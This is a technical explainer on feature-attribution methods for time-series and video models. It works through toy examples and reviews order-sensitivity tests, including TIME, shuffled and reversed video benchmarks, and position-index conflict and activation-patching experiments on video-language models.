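# Explaining time-series and video models when order and timing matter

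## Feature attribution and models of sequences

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input, such as a pixel in a photograph or a reading from a sensor, contributed to that output. The scores for one input form an attribution map, or saliency map, usually shown as a heatmap over the input. Many of the standard methods came from work on image classifiers in the 2010s. Researchers then applied them to time series and video, where the meaning of an input depends on when things happen as well as what happens.

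### Series, videos and the models that process them

A multivariate time series is a table in which each cell holds the value of one variable, such as a hospital patient's heart rate or blood pressure, at one time step. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual setting, in which a classifier takes the table and outputs a score for each class, and the attribution method returns a second table of the same shape, with a score for each cell. The paper's artificial series had 50 variables and 50 time steps, which gives 2,500 attribution scores. A forecaster takes the same kind of table but outputs future values. A video is a stack of frames, so its attribution map has one score for each pixel of each frame or, in coarser versions, one score per frame.

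Models differ in how they combine information across time. A recurrent network processes the series one step at a time and updates an internal state, so early values affect the output only through that state. A temporal convolutional network slides short filters along the time axis, and each added layer widens the span of time a unit covers. A transformer computes a weight for every pair of positions, which controls how much information passes between them. It has no built-in representation of order, so designers usually add a position code to each element.

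A 3D convolutional network for video slides its filters over height, width and time together, so a single filter can respond to a moving edge. Other action-recognition networks process frames separately and merge the results, either by aggregating the frames' scores or by relational reasoning across frames (Price and Damen, 2020, *Play Fair*). A video-language model typically converts a sample of frames into the kind of vectors a language model uses for words. The language model then processes these vectors together with a written question and generates an answer.

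A model of any of these types might draw on several kinds of temporal information:

- values: how high a reading is, or what is visible in a frame
- moments: when something occurs, counted from the start of the recording or by the clock
- order: which of two events came first
- lags and durations: how long one event follows another, and how long each lasts
- rates of change: how fast a reading climbs, or an object moves between frames
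- frequencies: how often a pattern repeats

Duration and frequency are linked in practice. Playing a recording at double speed halves every duration and doubles every frequency, but doesn't change the order of events.

### The standard attribution methods

Here $f(x)$ is the output being explained, usually the model's score for one class, and $x_i$ is one part of the input. The simplest attribution score for $x_i$ is the gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes when that part changes very slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used it in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* to draw saliency maps for individual images.

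Gradients are cheap and purely local, and that causes trouble where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input plainly made the difference between an output of 0 and an output of 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for "absent", and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the real input:

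$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores sum exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of an image and monitored the classifier's output. The score of a covered part is the original output minus the output after covering, so a positive score marks evidence for the class. *Grad-CAM* (2016) reports in an appendix that, among patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide, 35 pixels gave a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. For a time series, the corresponding choice is the length of the covered window.

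Occlusion removes one part while everything else stays in place. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages a part's contribution over all the orders in which parts could be added to the input. With $d$ parts forming the set $N$, and $v(S)$ for the output when only the parts in $S$ are present,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

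The bracket is the gain from adding part $i$ to the set $S$. The fraction is the chance that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. This is the order in which the calculation adds parts, not the order of events in time. An exact calculation needs $2^d$ values of $v$, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 parts, so practical methods use sampling. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, now the common name for Shapley-based explanations and several ways of estimating them.

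Two further methods use the internal layers of a network. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, which are coarse grids recording where each learned pattern occurs. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score over that map's $Z$ positions, adds the maps up and keeps the positive part:

$$L_{p} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{p}\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{p}}$$

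The result is a blurry map at the resolution of that layer, which software then enlarges to fit the input. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts at the output instead and passes the output's value back through the network, one layer at a time. In the basic rule each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units $i$ that feed it, in proportion to what each one supplied:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

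Here $x_i$ is the activity of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of its connection to unit $j$. The total score stays the same from layer to layer, so the input scores add up to $f(x)$.

### A four-step example

Suppose a monitoring model outputs the largest rise between neighbouring time steps, and the series is 2, 3, 7, 4. The successive changes are 1, 4 and −3, so the output is 4.

Occlusion with a baseline of zero gives misleading scores for a model that outputs the largest rise between consecutive steps. For the series 2, 3, 7, 4, the output is 4, from the jump between steps 2 and 3. Replacing step 3 with zero gives 2, 3, 0, 4, whose largest rise is also 4, so step 3 scores zero even though it is the top of the original jump. Replacing step 2 with zero gives 2, 0, 7, 4, whose largest rise is 7, so step 2 scores 4 − 7 = −3. Using the series mean, 4, as the baseline gives more sensible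 scores. Replacing step 3 then gives 2, 3, 4, 4 and an output of 1, for a score of 3, and replacing step 2 gives 2, 4, 7, 4 and an output of 3, for a score of 1.

| Method | Baseline | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Occlusion | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 0 | −3 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
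| Integrated gradients | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Shapley value | 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 0 | 4 |

In the Shapley row, step 1 gets 0.67 even though it has no part in the jump from 3 to 7. This is because some of the averaged cases include step 1 while steps 2 and 3 are at the baseline. In those cases the series rises from 2 to 4, which does not happen in the real recording.

### What "absent" means

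These rows differ because each method and baseline sets up a different comparison, not because of arithmetical errors. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every attribution method rests on such choices and that users should report them. Common baselines include zeros, the average input, a random training example and a blurred copy of the input. For image classifiers, Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a black image, arguing that the model's prediction for it is neutral, but Sarpong and Commey object that black pixels can carry information. There is no such convention for time series. Zero may be an ordinary temperature or a fatal heart rate, and *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stretch of a heart recording has no natural "off" state.

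Many methods express removal through a mask, an array of values between 0 and 1 with one entry for each part of the input. Where the mask $z$ holds 1 the original value stays, where it holds 0 the baseline takes over, and values in between blend the two:

$$\tilde{x}_i = z_i x_i + (1 - z_i)x'_i$$

Occlusion sets a hand-chosen block of entries to zero. Other methods search for a mask, such as the one that removes the fewest entries needed to make the class score drop sharply, and use it as the attribution map.

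Any method of removing part of an input may create an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in the model's training data, such as a heart recording that drops to a flat line for a fifth of a second and then resumes. Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that a model's score may fall after a perturbation because the result is unfamiliar, in which case the drop would be poor evidence of the missing part's importance. Integrated gradients and Shapley values can have the same problem, since both evaluate the model at mixtures of input and baseline.

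Attribution maps are usually tested by deletion and insertion. In a deletion test, the experimenter removes the highest-scored parts of the input first and tracks the model's output, which should fall quickly if the map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model computes. An insertion test starts from a baseline input and restores the highest-scored parts first, so the output should rise quickly. The area under each output curve summarises the result, and a faithful map should give a low area for deletion and a high one for insertion. The tests are popular largely because they require no human annotation.

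In the four-step series, occlusion scores with a baseline of 4 rank step 3 first and step 2 second. In the insertion test, adding the steps in that order raises the output from 0 to 3 and then to 4, as it should. In the deletion test, removing step 3 lowers the output from 4 to 1, but removing step 2 as well raises it to 2, because the filler value creates a new rise after step 1.

### One score for each cell

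The toy model responds to a difference between two neighbouring steps. Every row of the table divides that difference into separate amounts for separate steps, because an attribution map has one score for each cell or pixel and no place for a relation between two of them. The limit is visible in the general form that Lundberg and Lee gave to additive attribution methods, a class that includes SHAP. They treat an explanation as a simple model of its own,

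$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

where each $z_i$ is 1 if part $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and $\phi_0$ is the output with everything absent. The formula contains no term for two parts together. Sarpong and Commey work through the smallest case, a model that multiplies two inputs, $f = x_1x_2$, with both equal to 1. Against a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients and Shapley values both assign one half to each input, though neither has any effect without the other. A model that simply averaged the two inputs would get the same map.

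Researchers have extended both methods to score pairs of parts. These scores show that two cells acted jointly, but not whether their order, their spacing or something else was responsible. There are also many pairs to score, with more than three million in a series of 2,500 cells.

Several authors consider the loss especially serious for time series. *TIMING* (2025) notes that order and history shape the relationships between data points, and that general-purpose methods, which treat observations as independent, often miss these relationships. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) describes temporal models' reasoning as inherently relational, but it blames the way existing methods compute their scores more than the one-number format.

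In an electrocardiogram, the electrical recording of the heart, each beat has a small P wave, a sharp spike called the QRS complex and a slower T wave. Menadjiev and colleagues observe that cardiologists work with these named regions, and that a report that "sample 137 was important" leaves out their clinical meaning. In one of their recordings, two samples of equal height fall in different regions, so their values alone cannot distinguish them. Some clinical measurements depend on the time between two points rather than on any single sample. The QT interval, for example, runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, and doctors worry when it is too long. A classifier that had learned to measure this interval might produce an attribution map with bright spots at both ends, but so could one that responded only to the height of the signal at those two points. A doctor would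 have good reason to treat the two classifiers differently.

Price and Damen compare attribution methods on a clip of someone closing a cupboard. Their own method, which computes Shapley values for whole frames, gave its highest scores to the first frame, where the cupboard is open, and to the frame where the door has just shut. Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM highlighted only the first frame, and Grad-CAM scored the completed action as slight evidence against the class. The Shapley scores seem to explain the prediction better, since closing a door involves both states, but they don't show the order of those states. High scores for the same two frames in reverse order would fit a clip of someone opening a cupboard equally well.

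## Testing whether a model uses order

A model is order-sensitive if its output changes when the same contents appear in a different order. Testing whether a model distinguishes closing a cupboard from opening one therefore requires reordering the frames and checking whether the output changes. Standard attribution methods do not test this, because they remove parts of the input or blend them with a baseline and leave the rest in its original position.

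### Three models with the same scores

As an illustration, take a recording that contains two events, a rise followed by a fall, and three models that score it:

- Model A adds 0.5 for each event present.
- Model B outputs 1 if both events are present, and 0 otherwise.
- Model C outputs 1 if both events are present and the rise comes first, and 0 otherwise.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
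| Output with neither event | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with the rise only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with the fall only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with the rise, then the fall | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of the rise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of the fall | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pairwise interaction | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with the fall, then the rise | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Models A and B behave like the averaging and multiplying models described earlier, which also received identical scores. Model C gets the same Shapley values because its outputs match model B's in the first four rows of the table.

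An interaction index measures how far the joint effect of two parts differs from the sum of their separate effects. For two events it is

$$I_{\text{rise,fall}} = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{rise}) - v(\text{fall}) + v(\text{none})$$

This is 0 for model A, where each event contributes on its own, and 1 for models B and C, where neither event has any effect alone. When the recording has more parts, the Shapley interaction index calculates the same difference against every set $S$ of the other parts and takes a weighted average:

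$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\}) + v(S)\big]$$

The index separates model A from the other two, but it cannot separate B from C. Those two models give the same output for every subset of the recording, so any formula that uses only these outputs gives them the same scores, however many events it combines. Swapping the events separates them, because B still outputs 1 while C outputs 0.

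Deleting events does not test whether a model uses their order, because the remaining events stay in their original order. If a series rises and then falls, deleting one event leaves only the other, and no deletion puts the fall before the rise. Occlusion and the deletion and insertion tests have the same limitation, as do integrated gradients, which fade events in at their original time steps. Price and Damen's Element Shapley Values, the frame scores in the cupboard example, also keep the remaining frames in order.

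A test for interaction can also miss order sensitivity. Suppose a model computes $0.25x_1 + 0.75x_2$ from two readings, so that the later one counts for more. Readings of 4 and 8 give an output of 7, and swapping them gives 5. But the interaction index against a baseline of zeros is 7 − 1 − 6 + 0 = 0.

The result of a swap can also be ambiguous, because swapping two events changes their times as well as their order. Suppose model D outputs 1 if there is a rise in the first half of the recording and a fall in the second half. Swapping the events lowers its output to 0, as it does for model C, even though D only checks which half each event is in. Moving both events into the first half, with the rise still first, would distinguish the two models, because C would still output 1 and D would output 0.

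### Order tests for time series

*Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models* (Sood and Craven, 2021) presents TIME, a method that includes a test of whether a model uses order. TIME needs a trained model and a test set with the correct answers, and it describes the model's behaviour across the whole set rather than for a single prediction. A model that predicts deaths in intensive care from hourly readings can illustrate its stages.

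TIME begins by measuring whether the model needs a given variable, such as heart rate. It takes one patient's record, replaces the heart rate with another patient's heart rate from the same hours, and records how much the model's loss, a measure of its error, goes up. It then repeats the swap with other donors and for every other patient. For variable $j$ and the window from hour $k_1$ to hour $k_2$, the importance score is

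$$I(j,[k_1,k_2]) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{l\in S_i}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(y_i, f(X_{i\leftarrow l})\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(y_i, f(X_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $M$ is the number of patients, $S_i$ is the set of donors for patient $i$, $y_i$ is the correct answer, and $X_{i\leftarrow l}$ is patient $i$'s record with the window taken from donor $l$. A window that covers the whole stay gives the variable's overall importance. The donor values are real readings, so the method needs no artificial baseline. However, it can combine one patient's heart rate with another's blood pressure in a way that no real patient would show.

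TIME next looks for the smallest window such that the hours before it and the hours after it each account for less than $(1-\gamma)/2$ of the overall importance. With $\gamma = 0.95$, that limit is 2.5%. TIME finds the window by binary search, starting by swapping the first half of the series between patients and comparing the resulting importance with the limit. It shortens the swapped stretch if the importance is too high and lengthens it otherwise. After a few rounds, this gives the longest opening stretch whose importance is below the limit. TIME repeats the search from the other end to find the longest such closing stretch, and the window consists of the hours between the two.

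To test order, TIME keeps each patient's own readings and shuffles them inside the window. Heart rates of 80, 90, 100 and 110 might become 100, 80, 110 and 90. The mean, the maximum and the minimum stay the same, but the steady climb disappears. After many such shuffles, TIME calculates a p-value:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\text{number of shuffles with a mean loss no higher than the original} + 1}{\text{number of shuffles} + 1}$$

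If order helps the model, nearly every shuffle raises the loss and the p-value is small. With 50 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. If the model only averages the readings in the window, shuffling doesn't change the loss, so the p-value is 1.

Testing dozens of variables in several ways will produce some small p-values by chance. TIME therefore tests a variable's window only if the variable matters overall, and the order within the window only if the window matters. At each level of this hierarchy, it applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard correction that limits the false discovery rate (the expected share of findings that are false). Sood and Craven set the limit at 10%.

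TIME was tested on artificial data with known answers. Each data set had 1,000 series with 20 time steps and 10 variables, five of them relevant. Over 100 data sets and classifiers, TIME found 93% of the relevant variables, and on average 3.7% of its selections were false. The best of the comparison methods, a permutation test that treats every time step as a separate variable, found 84%, and 16% of its selections were false. SAGE, a Shapley-based method for whole data sets, found 81% and took about 40 times as long as TIME. The comparison probably favors TIME somewhat, because every relevant variable in the artificial data had a single unbroken window, as TIME assumes.

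Those figures concern which variables and time steps matter. For order, Sood and Craven ran larger simulations with 30 variables and 50 time steps. With the largest test set, TIME detected order effects with high accuracy and kept false discoveries within the limit. It did better when it shuffled a variable's whole series than when it shuffled only the window. Shuffling the whole series is an easier test to pass because it can carry values into or out of the window. Even a model that takes the maximum of one window, and so ignores order within it, will react to that change, as model D reacts to a swap.

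The order-sensitive models in these simulations used weighted averages, with a separate weight for each position in the window. They resemble the two-reading example above, where a later value counts for more. Unlike model C, none of them checked whether one event preceded another, so the simulations don't show how well TIME would detect that kind of dependence.

The intensive-care model was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, that predicted in-hospital deaths from the first 48 hours of a patient's stay. Its inputs were 76 hourly variables from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. TIME found 31 of them important. The windows almost always covered the later part of the 48 hours. For some variables, the order within the window also mattered, which Sood and Craven take as a sign that the network may have picked up trends.

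They then kept only the 31 variables, set all readings outside the windows to zero, and retrained the network. Its area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, was 0.836, compared with 0.838 for the original. Networks retrained on randomly chosen variables and windows averaged 0.801. This is good evidence that TIME selected useful variables and windows. Because the retrained network still received the hours in sequence, retraining on shuffled windows would have been needed to test whether order mattered.

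Because TIME relies on loss, it can also miss a model's response to order when that response does not make the predictions more accurate. This is a serious gap for someone who wants to know what drives a faulty model's outputs. For a model that adds up contributions from independent variables, with squared error as the loss, Sood and Craven prove that the expected importance of a relevant window is $2\,\mathrm{cov}(Y, g)$, where $Y$ is the correct answer and $g$ is that variable's contribution to the output. A contribution that varies a great deal but is uncorrelated with the correct answer therefore has an expected importance of zero.

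A significant order test can have several explanations. The network might follow a trend, give more weight to recent hours, or perform poorly on jagged series unlike any in its training data. It might also compare the timing of one variable with that of another, since shuffling heart rate alone disturbs its alignment with blood pressure. Sood and Craven also note that the method requires regularly sampled series of equal length and assumes that each variable has only one important window.

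### Shuffled and reversed videos

Shuffling the frames is an established test in video research, and it began as a way to check data sets as much as models. Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, traces it to work such as that of Sevilla-Lara and colleagues in 2021, who tried to identify which action-recognition data required a model to follow events over time. Such studies found that models could answer many questions about videos from the question's wording, a single frame, or frames in random order. The designers of later benchmarks, including TVBench, tried to write questions that models couldn't answer in these ways. The networks in the early studies are now out of date, but the procedure has hardly changed. Shuffling leaves each frame intact and changes only its position in the sequence, whereas freezing a frame also removes motion.

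Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Moment-Video*, compared shuffling a video's frames with removing the event. Their benchmark has 1,000 questions about brief events, such as a ball changing direction. Annotators marked exact times in a sample of 300 videos, and 88% of the events in that sample lasted no more than a second. Liu and colleagues gave three open-weight models the frames in order and then the same frames shuffled. For the 300 annotated videos, they also removed the frames that showed the event.

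| Model | All 1,000 questions: in order | All 1,000 questions: shuffled | 300 questions: in order | 300 questions: event removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27.3% | 19.4% | 30.7% | 15.7% |
| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 17.8% | 15.4% | 20.7% | 13.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 24.4% | 19.2% | 25.3% | 14.7% |

Removing the event lowered accuracy more than shuffling the frames did in all three models. Qwen's accuracy fell by 29% of its starting value after shuffling and by 49% after removal, though the exact ratio means little because the two figures come from different sets of questions. All three models also got most questions wrong with the frames in order, while people answered 84% of a sample correctly. Shuffling can't lower a model's accuracy on events it didn't understand in the first place.

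The breakdown by task is more informative. For questions about whether an event happened, shuffling the frames raised accuracy by about one point, while removing the event cut accuracy by more than half. This is consistent with a model that only needs to see the event somewhere in the video, although the removal result comes from only 40 questions. For counting questions, shuffling cut Qwen's accuracy from 21.4% to 11.0% and Gemma's from 17.2% to 8.1%, even though the answer to "how many times did the dog jump?" does not depend on which jump came first. Shuffling probably makes counting harder by scattering the frames of one jump so that they look like several jumps. A drop in accuracy after shuffling can therefore show that a model needs neighbouring frames to stay together without showing that it follows the order of events.

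In *INFACT*, Yang, Min and colleagues (2026) restricted the test to questions for which order should matter, namely those about actions, changes of state and the steps of a procedure. They gave 14 models 16 frames from each video, then shuffled or reversed the frames and measured the fraction of initially correct answers that each model abandoned. This fraction, the Temporal Sensitivity Score, ranges from 0 if the model kept every correct answer to 1 if it kept none.

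On questions that a viewer can answer from the video alone, scores averaged over shuffling and reversal ranged from 0.01 for PLLaVA-13B to 0.54 for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.1 at 0.32. On questions that also require knowledge of the world, Gemini reached 0.72, but eight of the twelve open-source models scored exactly zero. Yang and colleagues describe this as "temporal inertia", a tendency to keep an answer after the evidence for it is gone. In a check on 500 videos, scores did not rise steadily as the number of frames increased from 8 to 32.

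The zeros do not necessarily show that a model cannot perceive order. The order-sensitive questions in that group ask whether the steps of a procedure in a video are correct or incorrect, and a model that always gave the same reply would score exactly zero, whatever it could perceive. Yang and colleagues also made some of the procedure videos by shuffling the steps of a correct one. Shuffling these videos again will usually leave "incorrect" as the right answer, so a model that keeps giving that answer is not making a mistake.

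High scores are ambiguous too, because the measure counts any change from the original answer. A model may change its answer because it responds to the new order of events or because the strange footage disrupts its processing. To estimate the effect of disruption, Yang and colleagues also ran the test on questions that do not depend on order. Qwen3-VL-8B changed 28% of its correct answers on order-sensitive questions and 9% on the others. For InternVL3-8B, the figures were 14% and 6%. The gap suggests that both models use order on some questions, but nearly half of InternVL3-8B's raw score could come from general disruption.

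In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026), Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues compared video-language models with networks built for a single task. They tested each model on ordered and shuffled frames from two collections of face videos, MAFW (11 emotions) and DFEW (seven). They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of an emotion's examples that a model finds with how often it is right when it names that emotion.

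The two specialist classifiers, MAE-DFER and HiCMAE, lost 15–16% of their F1 scores. Most of the eight video-language models changed much less. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.601 to 0.578 on DFEW, and Qwen2.5-VL rose from 0.245 to 0.251 on MAFW. A few of the weaker models lost more in relative terms, with LLaVA-NeXT-Video falling by 9% on DFEW. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, because of their architecture, video-language models process a clip as a "bag of frames", an unordered collection of still images.

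The specialists' result shows that the clips contain order information that a network can use, but the conclusion about architecture goes too far. Qwen3-VL's F1 score hardly changed in this study, at 0.551 for ordered DFEW clips and 0.554 for shuffled ones. Yet when Rahman shuffled the videos of TempCompass, a set of 1,580 questions about short clips, the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter version fell from 74% to 56%. The size of the effect depended heavily on the kind of question. The 4-billion-parameter version got 97% of the questions about actions right with or without shuffling, but on questions about how something changes, such as a background going from pink to blue, shuffling lowered its accuracy from 78% to 43%.

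So Qwen3-VL can use order, but apparently does not on emotion clips. One possible reason is how video-language models sample frames. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the most telling facial expressions can last only a quarter to half a second, so sampling one frame per second may miss them. Shuffling the remaining frames would then lower performance only slightly, because the informative sequence was already missing.

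### Cues that survive a shuffle

A model may still reason about the order of events even if its score stays the same after the frames are shuffled. For example, if one frame shows a whole glass and another shows the same glass in pieces, their contents show which came first. A model that has learned how glasses break could infer the sequence from those contents and answer a question about it correctly, without using the order in which the frames arrived.

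Rahman found evidence that models' answers reflect how events usually unfold. TempCompass includes 95 clips that play backwards, and all seven models in the study were roughly 20 to 30 points less accurate on these than on the forward versions. For six of the seven models, between 59% and 75% of the errors were the answer that would have been right for the forward clip, compared with about 37% if the errors were random. Given a reversed time-lapse of a construction site, which looks like a demolition, the models answered that the building was going up.

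Written timestamps can also reveal frame order. Some video-language models receive a short text before each frame that gives its time in the clip. If the experimenter shuffles the frames and moves each text with its frame, a model that reads the times still has access to the original order. In Rahman's tests, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 57% on shuffled clips when the timestamps stayed in place and 62% when they moved with the frames. It scored 71% when both frames and timestamps were in their normal order.

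A drop in performance after shuffling is also hard to interpret, because shuffled footage jumps about in a way that almost no training video does. A model may fail on such out-of-distribution input even when the question has nothing to do with order. Reversal disrupts the footage less, since neighbouring frames stay together and motion remains smooth. For some questions, the reversed clip also has a definite correct answer. If an object moves left in the original, it moves right in the reversed clip, so an experimenter can check whether the model switched to the new correct answer or gave a wrong one.

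Some uses of time do not depend on order. On the speed questions in TempCompass, Rahman's models gained about 11 points from seeing the full video instead of a single frame, but lost at most a few points when he shuffled the frames. A shuffling test would therefore miss most of the benefit these models get from seeing several frames when they judge speed.

### Pixels, timestamps and position codes

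Even when a model clearly uses order, a behavioural test does not show where the model gets it. A video-language model can get order through what Rahman calls three channels: the sequence of the frames, timestamps written as text, and a position code that gives every token an index. A token is a vector that stands for a patch of a frame or a piece of text. The models he studied use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates a token's internal vectors by an angle that depends on its index, so the strength of the connection between two tokens depends on how far apart their indices are.

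These routes normally indicate the same order. Rahman made them conflict by reversing the frames while leaving each frame with its original position index. Shi and colleagues had used this intervention earlier, measuring how much probability a model still gave to the original answer. Rahman instead scored every reply against two answers, one that fits the forward clip and one that fits the reversed clip. As a control, he showed the models ordinary reversed clips, in which the position indices follow the new sequence.

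The table gives results for two TVBench tasks. In one, the model must identify which way something moves, and random guessing would be right 25% of the time. In the other, it must identify how a scene changes, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model and task | Ordinary reversal: reversed answer | Conflict: reversed answer | Conflict: forward answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B, direction | 63% | 61% | 6% |
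| Qwen3-VL 8B, direction | 79% | 65% | 5% |
| Molmo2 4B, direction | 65% | 5% | 62% |
| Molmo2 8B, direction | 60% | 8% | 67% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, scene change | 78% | 69% | 31% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, scene change | 77% | 69% | 32% |
| Molmo2 4B, scene change | 78% | 13% | 88% |
| Molmo2 8B, scene change | 78% | 15% | 85% |

Qwen3-VL and Molmo2 could both describe an ordinary reversed clip. When the position indices didn't match the sequence of frames, Qwen3-VL mostly continued to describe the reversed events, while Molmo2 switched to describing the forward ones. Only the indices differ between the two conditions, so they must have caused Molmo2's switch.

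The usual measures don't show this difference. On TempCompass, the 4-billion-parameter versions of Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL score 73% and 71%. Both families gain a little over 20 points from seeing the full video instead of one frame, and both lose 15 to 17 points when the frames are out of order. Scrambling only the position indices, while keeping the frames in order, lowers Molmo2's score nearly as much as shuffling the frames does, but it lowers Qwen3-VL's by only 3 to 6 points.

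Molmo2's design helps explain its behaviour. In a model with causal attention, each token receives information only from earlier tokens, so their order has an effect even without a position code. Molmo2 lets visual tokens exchange information in both directions, and Rahman notes that only RoPE constrains the flow between frames. If every frame keeps its original index, the reversed clip contains the same pairs of frame and index as the forward clip. Apart from the timestamps, Molmo2 may have had almost no information showing that the frames were reversed. If so, the position code did not override the visual input, but was the model's main source of information about frame order.

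But the type of attention cannot be the full explanation. PerceptionLM, the third family in the study, has causal attention like Qwen3-VL and a simple one-dimensional position code like Molmo2. Its answers fell between those of the other two, with about 71% forward and 20% reversed on TempCompass questions about changing attributes. Rahman suggests that both the attention and the position code contribute, but the families also differ in their training data, so his experiments cannot separate the causes.

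The TempCompass attribute questions give firm support for the result on Molmo2 and weaker support for the result on Qwen3-VL. Molmo2 again chose the forward answer almost every time. Qwen3-VL also favoured the forward answer overall, by 14 to 23 percentage points. Rahman attributes Qwen3-VL's preference to questions that a model can answer from one frame, for which reversal changes nothing visible. When he kept only questions that each model answered correctly from the full video and incorrectly from a single frame, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL favoured the reversed answer by 24 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 45. The 4-billion-parameter version showed no clear preference. He also tested the opposite conflict, with forward frames and reversed indices. Qwen3-VL then answered 87–90% of the attribute questions correctly and the two Molmo2 models of similar size answered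 31–37% correctly, which supports the distinction between the families.

How much a model depends on timestamps varies from question to question. Rahman picked out the questions that each model answered correctly with timestamps and incorrectly without them. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL had 78 such questions. When he reversed the timestamps, its accuracy was 49% on these and 94% on the 1,044 questions it had answered correctly both with and without timestamps. Part of that gap may come from how he selected the questions, since an answer that changes when timestamps are removed is probably a close call that other changes to the input would also flip.

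The spacing of the position indices mattered less. Rahman stretched or compressed the gaps between the frames' indices, as if the clip were running slower or faster, without changing the frames. Stretching the gaps eightfold lowered accuracy on questions about order from 74% to 68%. Accuracy on speed questions barely changed, so the models' answers about speed evidently do not depend on the spacing. The drop on order questions may partly be due to index values near the limit of the range used in training.

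All of these models have fewer than 10 billion parameters. A clip whose frames and indices disagree never occurs in normal use, and Rahman presents the conflict as a diagnostic, not as an estimate of how often models fail in practice. The diagnostic works only where a model can follow reversed footage. On a third TVBench task, which asks which of two everyday actions came first, Qwen3-VL was close to guessing even on ordinary reversed clips, so the conflict can't be used to test whether it uses order there.

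### Where order information appears inside the network

Behavioural tests examine only a model's inputs and outputs. Rahman also examined the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, using activation patching and a linear probe. Activation patching runs the model on a normal clip and stores its activations, then runs it on a disturbed clip and overwrites some of the activations with the stored ones. If the correct answer returns, the patched activations were sufficient to restore it.

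For shuffled clips, Rahman replaced the activations of the visual tokens with those from the unshuffled run. In Molmo2 and PerceptionLM, patching the input to the first layer fully restored normal accuracy. This result mainly checks the method, since the patch restores the ordered frames before the language model processes them. Qwen3-VL remained about 1.5 points short because its design feeds more visual information into the first three layers. Patching all three closed the gap.

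Patching the visual tokens in only the later half of the layers is more revealing. The 3-billion-parameter PerceptionLM scored 67% on normal clips and 53% on shuffled ones, and late patching left it at 53%. The 4-billion-parameter Molmo2 scored 73% on normal clips and 55% on shuffled ones, and late patching raised it to 69%. In PerceptionLM, then, the early layers had already passed on the effects of the wrong order, and correcting the visual tokens later could not undo them, whereas in Molmo2 the late correction undid most of them.

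Damage from wrong position indices behaves differently. Rahman gave Qwen3-VL normal frames with reversed indices, which lowered the 4-billion-parameter version's accuracy from 70% to 66%. He then replaced the activations entering the fourth layer with those from a normal run, but accuracy stayed at 66%. The remaining layers still used the reversed indices, which was enough to cause the entire loss.

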